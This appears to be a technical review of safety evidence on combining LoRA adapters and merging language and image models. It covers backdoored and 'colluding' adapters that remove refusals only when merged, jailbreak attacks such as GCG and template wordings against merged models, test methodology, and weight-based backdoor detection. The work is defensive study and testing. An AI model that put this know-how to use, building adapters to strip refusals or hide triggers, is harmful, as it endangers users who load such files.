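In every TrojanMerge experiment, the researchers merged two altered models. They never merged an altered model with a clean one, so the results can't show that both alterations were necessary. One altered model might have been enough to make the merged model unsafe. If so, a user who downloaded one bad file would be in nearly as much danger as a user who downloaded two.

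The merge coefficients could also explain some of the harmful responses. Where the researchers did not specify the merge settings, they tried different combinations of them and kept the one that produced the most harmful responses. This is a fair way to look for the worst case, but a model that answers 23% of harmful requests with one adapter at normal strength may answer far more when that adapter is scaled up, even without a second adapter.

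The Mistral figures make it unlikely that either model was simply harmful all along. The models answered 23.1% and 26.2% of the requests alone and at least 71.9% once merged, so something about the merge added more than 45 points. The test lacks a control that merges each altered model with the other's original version, at the same coefficients. *LoRango* used swapped pairs as this control for image adapters.

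Even with that control, the figures for whole models, such as the 85.4% rate, would not transfer directly to two small LoRA adapters. *TrojanMerge* merged its models onto a pre-trained base that had not been through safety training, so the ability to refuse came from the models being merged. Someone who loads LoRA adapters onto a chat model starts with a base that already refuses. LoRA can also weaken an attack. In *LoBAM*, Yin (2025) found that backdoors in merged models became much less effective when the attacker trained the malicious model with LoRA, then described a way to restore them.

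### Results from other laboratories

Researchers other than the inventors have tested only two of these attacks. One is LoRATK, and the Qwen result from Li and colleagues, who surveyed fine-tuning security, supports the original finding. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which would also count gibberish as compliance. The merged model probably wasn't producing gibberish, because it still answered 72% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, about one percentage point less than before.

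The repetition, however, covered only the backdoor for harmful requests, used one merging method and relied on 99 test requests. The researchers also gave no refusal rate for the merged model without the trigger, so a model that had stopped refusing altogether would have produced the same figures as one with a well-hidden backdoor. Their test therefore confirms that the merge can make a model unsafe, but not that the model seems safe until the trigger appears.

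*LoRango* tested MasqLoRA for comparison with its own attack. On SDXL, a single MasqLoRA adapter succeeded in 90.3% of cases, against the 99.6% that Lyu and colleagues had reported for that model. On two newer image models, SD3 and FLUX, it succeeded in only 20% and 25%. LoRango's own attack succeeded in 95% and 80% on those models, but each of these figures comes from 20 images. The 80% is 16 successes out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. No one has repeated the MasqLoRA test that concerns combinations, in which several modules ran together.

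Published attacks are worth repeating because some fail when others try them. Li and colleagues also reran an attack that edits a model's weights directly. Its inventors had reported near-perfect success on GPT-2, an old model, but on recent small models its success rate never exceeded 40%, and in half the cases it had almost no effect. They also tested backdoors reported to spread from one language to others. The original paper had reported success rates above 90% on larger models, but the backdoors did not spread in any of Li and colleagues' 24 attempts. Another attack, which hides its trigger in the model's internal representation of words, worked every time in all 18 set-ups.

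No such check exists yet for attacks in which neither part is supposed to be harmful alone. *Colluding LoRA* still has no recorded reproduction, and a search in early December 2026 found none for LoRango or TrojanMerge. A listing of *Colluding LoRA* links to two datasets but to no models, so another laboratory might have to make its own adapters first.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the simplest threat, a backdoor that survives a merge in a language model, which two teams have shown is possible. LoRango gives good evidence, from one team, that two image adapters can be harmful only when combined. Ding's experiment is so far the only evidence that language-model adapters can jointly remove refusals. A second laboratory could test that claim with a few hundred requests.

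## Tests with ordinary adapters and merged models

Most people who load two adapters together will never encounter a pair designed to do harm, but they may encounter two adapters made in good faith that accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in merged models, and the most systematic experiment so far added only one skill at a time.

### One unsafe model in a merge

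In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that if one model in a merge readily answers harmful requests, the merged model may do so too. They gave their merged models fixed requests and judged the responses with Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. As a remedy, they proposed using synthetic safety examples to set the coefficients for each merge.

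This kind of accident happens only when one of the merged models is unsafe. Openly uncensored models are easy to get, but a tester who runs each model separately would detect them. An unsafe merge is harder to predict when every model in it passes on its own.

### A maths adapter on three models

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark called SkillSafe-Bench in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They started with three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and added two skills to each, separately. One was a LoRA adapter they had trained on maths problems, and the other was a public version of the model with its refusals removed. They merged each pair using four methods (task arithmetic, linear merging, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES) and five merge coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, which made 120 merged models.

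Each model received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, once each. A response counted as harmful only if both HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3 labelled it harmful. The researchers labelled 100 responses by hand and agreed with this joint verdict on 84. Using Llama Guard alone would have produced harmful response rates 10 to 40 percentage points higher.

The table gives harmful response rates (%) for the merges made with task arithmetic. On Qwen and Llama, the four methods' rates were within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

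| Base model and added skill | No merge | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama, maths | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral, maths | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
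| Mistral, uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

The maths adapter never raised the rate on Qwen or Llama. On Mistral it raised the rate about as much as the uncensored model did, although its training had nothing to do with safety. Mistral had answered almost half of the requests to begin with, and Ma and colleagues conclude that a harmless merge raises the rate only in models with weak refusals.

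The first two rows are better read as showing no measurable harm from the maths adapter. The apparent safety gains for Qwen and Llama are mostly a scoring error. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, and its official check counts a response as a failure only if the model reproduces the text. The two judges flagged 21% of Qwen's responses to these requests, while the official check flagged none. A change in how often the judges were wrong could therefore look like a change in safety.

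Two cases are the study's best evidence that an ordinary adapter can weaken a model that refuses well. An adapter trained on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised the smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful responses from 20% to 28%, and the researchers' weight-based screen did not detect the problem. A maths adapter raised the rate for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 8% to 14%. This increase, about 24 more harmful responses out of 400, is hard to attribute to chance.

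### Same pass, different resistance

Ma and colleagues then drew 50 of the 400 requests at random and attacked some of the merged models. Their main tool was GCG, an automated search that adds a string of text to a request and keeps adjusting it to make the model more likely to comply. With the maths adapter at a coefficient of 0.6, Qwen answered 10% of the plain requests and 28% of the attacked ones, while Llama answered 6% and 12%. When the search ran five times as long, Qwen answered 40% of the attacked requests and Llama still answered 12%.

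A simpler attack worked better. The researchers put each request in six ready-made wordings, one plain and five taken from public jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals), and sent the judges only the response that looked least like a refusal. Qwen's maths merges failed this template attack 66% to 76% of the time, and Llama's 22% to 24%. Both had looked about equally safe on the fixed requests, so those results could not have predicted the difference.

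Most of Qwen's weakness existed before the merge. The next table compares models with and without the maths adapter at a coefficient of 0.6, in per cent. Each template rate comes from 50 requests, and Llama's rate covers more than one maths merge.

| Base model | Fixed requests, no merge | Fixed requests, with maths | Template attack, no merge | Template attack, with maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
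| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 8 | not reported | 22–24 |

Gemma answered the fewest fixed requests of any model in the study, yet the template attack succeeded against it more than half the time, with or without the adapter. Only the larger Qwen model answered noticeably more requests under attack with the adapter than without it, 35 out of 50 compared with 27. That increase could be chance, but it is consistent with the rise in the same model's fixed-request rate. There is no template result for unmerged Llama, so whether the adapter changed that model's resistance is unknown.

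The choice of attack can reverse a test's conclusion. GCG broke Gemma's maths merge only 4% of the time, so a tester who relied on it would have called the model very safe. GCG can even lower the rate of harmful answers. Qwen merged with the uncensored model at full strength gave harmful answers to 66% of plain requests and 58% of attacked ones. An attack result is therefore a lower limit on how often a determined person could get harmful answers, and a tester should keep the plain result alongside it.

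The template attack hardly adapts, although Ma and colleagues present their results as a case for adaptive tests. Its wordings were fixed in advance, and one of them, which presents the request as fiction, broke Qwen's maths merge 74% of the time by itself. Fixed tests missed the problem here because their wording was too easy. A static test that sent each request once plainly and once inside that fictional frame could have found most of the weakness.

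The researchers had also decided beforehand to report a general gap between static and adaptive results only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap was large on some models and close to zero on others, so they changed the claim to say that static results don't predict resistance to attack, and they disclosed the change. The six models support that narrower claim well.

None of the 120 merges put two adapters together, so the design leaves out the main question for someone who combines adapters. Each merge added one skill to one base model. Half used a deliberately uncensored model, and the other 60 used only one maths adapter per base model, applied at five strengths by four methods.

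### Sixty merges of ordinary fine-tuned models

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, tested merged pairs of fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned each of six chat models on five separate datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of maths. Merging every pair of the five versions gave ten merged models per chat model, or 60 in all. Before any attack, the merged models answered on average between 0% and 4% of AdvBench's harmful requests, depending on the base model. The separate fine-tuned models had also refused nearly all of these requests.

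This is good evidence that ordinary pairs usually go on refusing plain harmful requests. TrojanMerge's control merges, which used unaltered models, are consistent with it. But the 60 merges draw on only five datasets, and the researchers trained every model with the same settings. AdvBench's requests are also short and blunt, so a model can easily recognise them as harmful.

The researchers then looked for a single piece of text that, when added to a harmful request, would get harmful responses from many merged models with the same base. The table shows average harmful response rates in per cent.

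| Base model | Merged pairs, no attack | Single fine-tuned models, attacked | Merged pairs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 38 | 66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 32 | 61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 33 | 68 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 4 | 49 | 89 |
| Qwen 7B | 3 | 42 | 78 |
| Gemma 7B | 4 | 35 | 75 |

On every base model, the attack worked far more often on merged pairs than on single fine-tuned models. The researchers had tuned the attack on other merged models, so it may have worked better on merged pairs for that reason, rather than because merging had weakened them. A fair comparison would need a second attack, tuned with equal effort on single fine-tuned models and tested on both kinds.

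Zhe and colleagues explain the weakness in two ways that seem to conflict. In one passage they say that merged models inherit it from the base model and that merging does not damage their safety training. In another they say that it arises primarily from merging. The results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma in *When Skills Meet Safety* favour the first explanation, because those models failed the template attack about as often before a merge as after it.

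The attack rates also count some answers that would help nobody. Two people read 50 of the successful attacks on a merged Llama 2 model and found that 34 contained specific, usable harmful content. The other 16 were vague or wrapped in role play. If that sample is typical, the 66% for Llama 2 7B includes about 45% that were seriously harmful:

0.66 × 34/50 ≈ 0.45

Results also varied with the pair. On Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded on average 76% of the time against a merge of Alpaca and maths, but 44% against a merge of maths and one of the programming datasets. Although both merges used the same base model and included maths, a tester who had tried only the second would have underestimated the danger of the first.

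Fine-tuning the merged models on 1,000 examples of refusing this kind of attack reduced its success rate to between 16% and 21% on the three base models tested. Those examples came from the attack itself, so the improvement may not extend to other attacks.

### Merging two safety skills

Merging can damage safety skills other than refusal. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model, one to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They trained all of each model's weights rather than LoRA adapters, then merged the two models in equal parts.

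The table shows three of their merging methods, plus a later run in which they trained the refuser on much less data. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
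| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |
| DARE-TIES merge, less refusal data | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

The first three merges kept nearly all of the refusal behaviour but lost nearly all of the grading. Testing only refusals would have missed this loss, and a service that used the grades to decide which requests to pass to a human would have stopped working. The merged models also refused about 20–25% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original.

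The two updates were almost at right angles to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction), so they did not pull in opposite directions. But the refuser's update was four to five times larger in each layer, and TIES and DARE-TIES favour larger changes. The difference in size was probably partly because the refuser was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on 9,000.

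Choudhary and colleagues therefore trained a second refuser on 9,000 examples. By itself, it refused 77% of jailbreaks. After a DARE-TIES merge with the grader, the merged model refused 29.2%, almost the same as the original model with no extra safety training. Grading improved only to 20%, so the merge lost most of both skills. A linear merge of the same two models still refused 58.8% of jailbreaks.

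The accidental loss of safety from merging these two safety-trained models looks severe, but it may be overstated because the researchers counted refusals, not harmful answers. The grader alone refused only 0.8% of jailbreaks, probably because it replied with a grade, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Some of the merged model's non-refusals may also have been grades. A judge that checked them for usable instructions would show how many were dangerous.

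*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns of a similar problem with adapters: merging a refusal adapter with one for another skill can weaken the refusals. The warning appears in the paper's ethics statement, and the paper does not measure the effect. The statement also recommends reporting the worst result across tasks as well as the average, since a good average can hide the loss of one skill.

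### How the results fit together

An ordinary adapter did no measurable harm on two models, clear harm on a third, and modest harm in two other cases. Sixty merged pairs refused almost every plain request but failed under attack. These findings are compatible if models refuse some requests by a wide margin and others only narrowly.

Take again the imaginary model that refuses whenever its refusal score is above zero. The base model scores 1.0 on a certain request, and an ordinary adapter lowers that to 0.4. Now add a jailbreak that takes off another 0.5:

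| Model | Plain request | Same request with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0, refuses | 0.5, refuses |
| With one adapter | 0.4, refuses | −0.1, answers |

The two models differ only under the jailbreak. If the base model had started at 0.3, it would have failed under the jailbreak even without the adapter, and the adapter would have made it answer the plain request.

One plausible explanation for these results is that the models differ in how close they are to complying when they refuse. Many of Mistral's refusals may have been so close that even a maths adapter was enough to change them. Qwen2.5-7B may refuse plain requests by a wide enough margin to withstand a maths adapter but not a jailbreak, and Llama's margin may be wide enough for both. Nobody in these studies measured the margins. Ma and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which models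 break under attack and found none.

The difference in starting rates is easier to explain. Llama-3.1-8B answered 17% of HarmBench's requests, while the merged Llama 3 models answered 1% of AdvBench's. The two lists contain different requests, HarmBench's includes the copyright items that misled the judges, and the Llama versions differ, so these rates can't be used to judge which model is safer.

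### Whether adapters can pool their knowledge

Some research suggests that combined adapters may be less dangerous than they sound. In *Position* (2025), Chen, Hoang and colleagues urge researchers to stop devising new ways to reuse LoRA adapters until they know when reuse works. They doubt that a model with two adapters can combine what each has learned.

Their main experiment used invented facts about people. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and another learned where the spouses lived. The researchers then loaded both and asked where a person's spouse lived, which requires a fact from each. They tried six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On invented facts about real people and places, the models answered 1% to 9% of these questions correctly.

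They also prove that, in a very simple one-layer network, an adapter that changes one fact affects the output only for inputs that resemble the question it was trained on. A question that needs two facts partly resembles both training questions, so adding the adapters gives a blend of the two answers. The correct answer would require using the first fact to look up the second. The proof does not apply directly to language models, which have many layers, but the experiment's result matched its prediction.

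If the same holds for dangerous knowledge, combining two adapters that each contain half of a harmful procedure would seldom produce the whole. That would rule out one way for a combination to be worse than its parts. But combined adapters can apparently use facts from both if their training data also includes worked examples of two-step reasoning. When the data for both adapters included such examples, accuracy rose to between 74% and 95%. It still reached 43% to 92% when the examples linked different pairs of relationships from the one in the test.

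The argument also doesn't apply to refusals. A base model may already be able to answer a harmful request but refuse to, in which case an adapter only has to disrupt the refusal. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives an example of merging that made a model less cautious without adding hazardous knowledge. It describes merging each of two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its earlier version from before chat training. As the share of the earlier version grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model avoids toxic text, fell towards the earlier version's level. Qwen's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed between 60% and 62%.

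That paper argues that such merges add no new risk to the public, because anyone can already download the earlier version. This is a fair point about attackers, but it doesn't address the risk to someone who merges models for another purpose and expects the result to be as safe as the chat model.

One of Chen and colleagues' own results points to the same danger. They combined two adapters trained on easier maths problems and tested them on harder ones. A Qwen model specialised in maths solved 68% of the harder problems with no adapters, 34% when the researchers averaged the two adapters, and 27% when a routing method chose between them. They suspect that the adapters, which had learned to solve problems in plain words, suppressed the model's tendency to use code. Refusing is also a behaviour of the base model, and adapters that can't pool their knowledge might still suppress it. Each maths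 adapter may have done the same damage alone, so the result doesn't prove an interaction effect.

### Combinations of published adapters

The most direct test of accidental harm would load together several adapters published by different people and measure how often the model still refused. A limited search in early December 2026 found no such study, though one may exist. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) comes close. It merges four audited adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, but the losses it reports are in maths and programming.

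Adapters made in one laboratory are a poor substitute for those published by unrelated people in at least one respect. Zhe and colleagues trained all their models with the same learning rate and batch size, and Ma and colleagues gave every adapter the same rank. Unrelated publishers choose these settings independently, so the sizes of their adapters' updates may differ widely. In the merges of the grader and the refuser, a difference in update size seems to have determined which skill survived.

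## Choosing the adapters and combining them

Loading several strangers' adapters onto one model takes only a few commands. It is harder to choose adapters whose results apply beyond the test and to make sure the tested model contains what the tester thinks it does. The work has four steps: choosing the adapters, checking each file, testing each adapter alone, and combining them as users do.

### Which adapters the result will cover

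An organisation that serves a fixed set of adapters should test that set. It then has no need to sample, and every result concerns a model that someone will run. The conclusion applies only to its own service and to the versions it tested.

Someone who wants to protect the public might instead test a hub's most popular adapters. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, analysed 24 days of logs from an image service run by Alibaba. Of the 874 adapters used, the 44 most popular accounted for 53.5% of uses, and the median adapter appeared only five times. Testing a few dozen adapters could therefore cover much of what people run. It would give no evidence about the hundreds of others, and it would miss a new malicious adapter, which starts with no users. Download counts can also mislead, as they did for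 the repository that posed as OpenAI's.

A random sample lets a tester estimate what share of a hub's adapters have some fault. This works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If 3% of adapters were malicious, a random sample of 100 would still miss them all about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If a test of 100 adapters finds no problems, the true share with problems could still be up to about 3%. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face hub holds hundreds of thousands of adapters. Three percent of those would be thousands of files.

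Adapters from one publisher may also share a fault. In a pool of 958 adapters that Liu and colleagues assembled, at least half the publishers had uploaded only one, but one had uploaded 99. If that person's training recipe weakened refusals, about a tenth of the pool would have the same fault from a single cause. A tester can avoid this by drawing publishers at random and taking one adapter from each, but the measured fault rate then applies to publishers rather than to adapters.

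### Two ready-made pools

The 958 adapters are the best available stand-in for the adapters the public makes for one language model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues also collected 1,956 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The Llama adapters vary much more than those a laboratory makes itself. Their ranks run from 4 to 512, and the most common are 16, 8 and 64. Most change all the usual matrices in every layer, but 91 change only two kinds of matrix.

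The researchers filtered the pool to study whether old adapters could help with new tasks. They left out adapters that lacked licence information, weren't in the safetensors format, or had unusual LoRA settings or abnormally large weights. A safety tester has reason to keep some of these, because users can still load them. A tester who has to exclude them should report how many and why.

Testing an average of the whole pool could miss unsafe combinations, because averaging weakens each adapter. When Liu and colleagues averaged all 958 adapters to measure task performance, each acted at about 0.1% of its normal strength. Such a blend could refuse every harmful request even if many pairs from the same pool failed at full strength.

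The other pool is Lots-of-LoRAs, which Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made for *Compress then Serve*. They trained more than 1,000 adapters on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, one for each of 1,000 language tasks, nearly all at rank 16. The collection includes the exact training data, so a tester can confirm that an adapter was not trained on harmful material. This makes it well suited to testing whether harmless adapters can accidentally weaken refusals. It can't show how often that happens on a hub, because one team made all the adapters in much the same way. Failures on a Mistral base also may not carry over to models that refuse more firmly, because the Mistral model in SkillSafe-Bench refused weakly even without an adapter.

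### What people load together

After choosing the adapters, the tester has to decide which to combine. The obvious guide is records of what users do, which exist for image models, though usage varies so much that one service's records are a poor guide to another's. In the Alibaba logs, 1.6% of 68,195 records loaded more than one adapter, and none loaded more than six. In *SwiftDiffusion*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied two image services for online retailing and found two adapters in 91% of requests to one and 19.2% of requests to the other.

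The same few combinations tend to recur. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 274 adapters that appeared at least ten times in the log. Only 68 of the 37,401 possible pairs occurred three times or more. In 85.8% of the requests that loaded several adapters, every pair was one of these 68. A tester with this log could cover most joint use by testing a short list of pairs, though a request with three adapters still needs a test of all three together.

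Civitai may offer a larger record. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) describes metadata for 40.6 million images on the site, including the adapters used to make them, and *ImageGem* (2025) links the site's users, images and adapters. Such data could show how often adapters appear together, but only in images people chose to publish.

Researchers often choose the combinations themselves. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024) uses 480 sets of adapters meant to be compatible, with exactly one character in each set. Choosing compatible adapters makes sense for judging picture quality, but it could exclude the clashes that a safety test should find. *LoRASpace* (2026) uses pools of 11 to 17 adapters and loads up to eight at once, more than any request in the Alibaba logs.

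A search in early December 2026 found no equivalent data for language models. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a log of 250,138 real requests to five adapters, but each request names only one adapter. *S-LoRA* had no adapter log, so it used traffic to different chatbots and treated each chatbot as an adapter.

This gap limits any claim about real risk. Across everyone who combines adapters, the harmful response rate is

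u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + u₃h₃ + …

where each h is the rate for one combination and each u is that combination's share of joint use. A laboratory can measure every h. Suppose it tests 100 pairs and one fails badly. If a third of users load that pair, the problem is urgent, and if nobody does, it is a curiosity. Without the u values, the tester can report that one pair in 100 failed, but not how many people are exposed.

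### Checking each file

An adapter may not suit the model that a tester loads it on. *Audit Before You Merge* proposes two quick checks. The adapter's configuration must name exactly the base model under test, and the adapter must change the weights by more than a trivial amount. The paper measures that amount by the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and requires it to be above 1.0.

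They searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, shuffled the results and took 40 for each model. Only 6 of the 80 passed, all for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had a near-zero change. Of 120 adapters sampled for three other base models, 12 passed.

Most of the rejected adapters named another base model, often another version of the same one, and may work well with it, so these figures don't mean that nine in ten public adapters are broken. The sample also came from search results, which favour some files over others, so it shows how often someone searching by a model's name would pick an adapter that doesn't fit. An exact comparison of names can also reject an adapter whose configuration lists a copy of the right model under a different account, so a tester should look into a mismatch before dropping the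 adapter.

The norm cut-off of 1.0 is also too strict for safety work. One adapter in the study with a norm of 1.07 lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 5.3 points, while a maths adapter with a norm of 16.62 lowered it by 4.7. An adapter with a norm slightly below 1.0 could plausibly have a similar effect. The one clearly empty adapter the researchers examined had a norm of 0.02, so a cut-off of 0.1 would have excluded it while keeping more of the small adapters that affect the model.

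Running the model briefly is a useful extra check, but it can't replace reading the configuration. On ten short prompts, the model with the empty adapter gave exactly the same answers as the base model. Comparing answers this way takes little compute and can also show whether the software has switched an adapter on. But an adapter made for Llama 3 looked normal on Llama 3.1, because it changed the model's most likely next word on two prompts out of ten, and the sound adapters changed it on two to four.

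An adapter's page may offer little else to check. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which concerns adapters for making child sexual abuse images, examined information on 63,288 image adapters and found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter. Testers should save each file's hash so that they can detect later changes.

### How a faulty file misleads a safety test

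The hub page for that Llama 3 adapter listed it as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its configuration gave Llama 3 as its base model. When the researchers added it to four sound adapters, the merged model's GSM8K score fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Their original set of four, which included both this adapter and the empty one, scored 49.1%, 12.4 points below the sound set. Almost all of that gap came from the wrong-base adapter, because adding the empty one to the sound set changed the score by only 0.3 points.

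*Audit Before You Merge* attributes the damage to the mismatch. That is likely, but the adapter also had a norm of 46, almost three times that of any sound adapter in the set. The comparison doesn't include a run of the same adapter on Llama 3. If the adapter damaged maths there too, the cause would be the adapter itself.

In a safety test, the same fault could raise a false alarm. An adapter's changes are meant for particular base weights, and on other weights they may disrupt refusals that they would leave intact on the right base. A tester who saw the combination fail might blame the interaction between adapters when the cause was a single adapter applied to the wrong base.

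Testing on the wrong base model could also make an unsafe pair look safe. A model damaged badly enough to write nonsense gives no usable instructions, so a judge would score it as safe. A hidden behaviour might fail on the wrong base but work on the right one, although the *LoRango* pairs usually still worked on a related image model. If one adapter is empty, the tester reports that the pair is safe after testing only the other.

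Users sometimes run an adapter on a different version of the base model from the one it was trained on. Cloudflare's *Public LoRA adapters* lists three adapters, for coding, classifying toxic comments and summarising articles, as compatible with both version 0.1 and version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct. Developers normally train an adapter on one version, so each of the three can probably be run on at least one version it was not trained on. A tester working for Cloudflare's customers should test both versions, because customers can choose either, and should not report a result from one version as if it applied to the other.

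### Testing each adapter alone

Each adapter then needs its own run, with the same requests, judge and coefficient as in the later combination. The GSM8K results in *Audit Before You Merge* show how much this matters. Adding the four sound adapters at full strength cost the Llama model about 10 points, which looks like interference between them. The changes with one adapter at a time were −2.2 points for the code adapter, −4.7 for maths, −5.3 for general language and +1.6 for medicine:

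−2.2 − 4.7 − 5.3 + 1.6 = −10.6

The separate results account for the whole loss, within the margin of error. On Mistral, a maths adapter alone raised the maths score by 2.9 points, and a general-language adapter alone lowered it by 13.3. Adding these effects predicts a loss of 10.4 points, but the pair lost only 5.1. Without the single-adapter runs, both losses would have looked like harm from combining the adapters. These are maths scores, and refusals may behave differently.

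*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used Lots-of-LoRAs to study how well an adapter keeps its skill after a merge. Its selection was stricter, keeping only the 81 tasks on which the adapter alone scored at least 99%. This prevents errors caused by a weak adapter from being blamed on the merge. A safety tester should keep adapters that do badly alone, since people use those too, but report their combinations separately.

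Rahamim and colleagues also merged each adapter with randomly drawn partners, repeated this several times and averaged the scores. In a related experiment with adapters that each taught a single fact, the ones that merged best kept their fact whichever partners they had. A few partners per adapter would be enough if safety worked the same way, but colluding adapters are built so that their safety depends on the partner. Averaging would hide them, because an adapter that fails with one partner in 50 still passes 98% of the time, so the tester should keep the result for every pair.

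### Combining them as users do

The method and strength of a combination can matter as much as the choice of adapters. *Audit Before You Merge* merged the same four sound adapters in several ways. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| How the four adapters were combined | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7 | 62.8 |
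| Added at full strength | 60.3 | 44.5 |
| Added at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 |

Halving the coefficients removed almost all the damage to maths and a good part of the damage to programming. A safety tester who chose half strength because it gave the best task scores might miss a failure that users would encounter at full strength. Where service logs exist, testers can use them to choose the strength. The Alibaba logs record the strength of every adapter in every request.

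Loading order doesn't affect a plain sum, apart from rounding, but it matters in methods that adjust each new adapter according to those already loaded. One method in *Audit Before You Merge* removes from each new adapter whatever overlaps with the earlier ones, so the first adapter stays whole and a later one may lose part of its effect. With DARE, the tester also needs to record the random seed, the number that determines which changes the software deletes.

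Rounding is easier to overlook. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Software has to round the result when it merges an adapter into such weights, whereas loading the adapter separately can preserve its small changes in full. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared merging with separate loading on 51 adapters trained to stop Gemma and Llama models from following misleading hints in multiple-choice questions.

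The researchers had decided in advance to accept merged results only if at least 99% of 3,406 answers stayed the same and three summary rates moved by no more than two points. Only 3 of the 51 adapters met that rule. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, so merging changed about 30 to 260 answers for each adapter. Most summary rates barely moved, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The rates moved more for one training method, which made small changes to many weights. On Gemma, merging made models trained this way follow misleading hints 3.3 points more often for the kind of hint used in training, and 5.9 points more often for other kinds. Gupta and colleagues think that rounding erased part of the training.

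A single weight shows how this can happen. Between 0.03125 and 0.0625, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/4096, or about 0.00024. Take a weight of 0.046875 and two adapters that each add 0.0001 to it:

| How the adapters are applied | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| Both loaded separately | 0.047075 |
| Merged one after the other, rounding each time | 0.046875 |
| Added together first, then merged once | 0.047119 |

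Merging the adapters one at a time leaves the weight unchanged, because each change is less than half a step and is rounded away. Adding the two changes together first moves the weight up a whole step, which is more than their sum. The same two files at the same coefficients have produced three different weights.

Gupta and colleagues tested one adapter at a time and did not measure refusals, so the effect of merging on a safety test of combined adapters is unknown. If merging changed refusals as often as it changed the most affected answers, it would alter about 30 verdicts in a test of 400 requests, though many of these changes might cancel out. Some users load adapters separately and others download a merged file, so a tester who wants to cover both groups has to run both versions.

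## Screening adapters by their weights

A safety test that runs the model can miss a backdoor if no request contains the trigger. The weights that produce the hidden behaviour are always in the adapter file, so researchers have tried to detect them there. Malware scanners look for malicious code, but a backdoor is behaviour the model has learned, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

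Screening an adapter by its weights is also fast. The statistic proposed in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor for an adapter on a small Qwen model.

### One detector, step by step

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built detectors for backdoored adapters on three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each detector uses the adapter's changes to four matrices in the model's 21st layer. These matrices belong to the attention mechanism, which controls how the model uses earlier words in a text.

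For each matrix, the software first computes the update BA and its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Each singular value measures how strongly the update acts along one of several separate directions. A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values.

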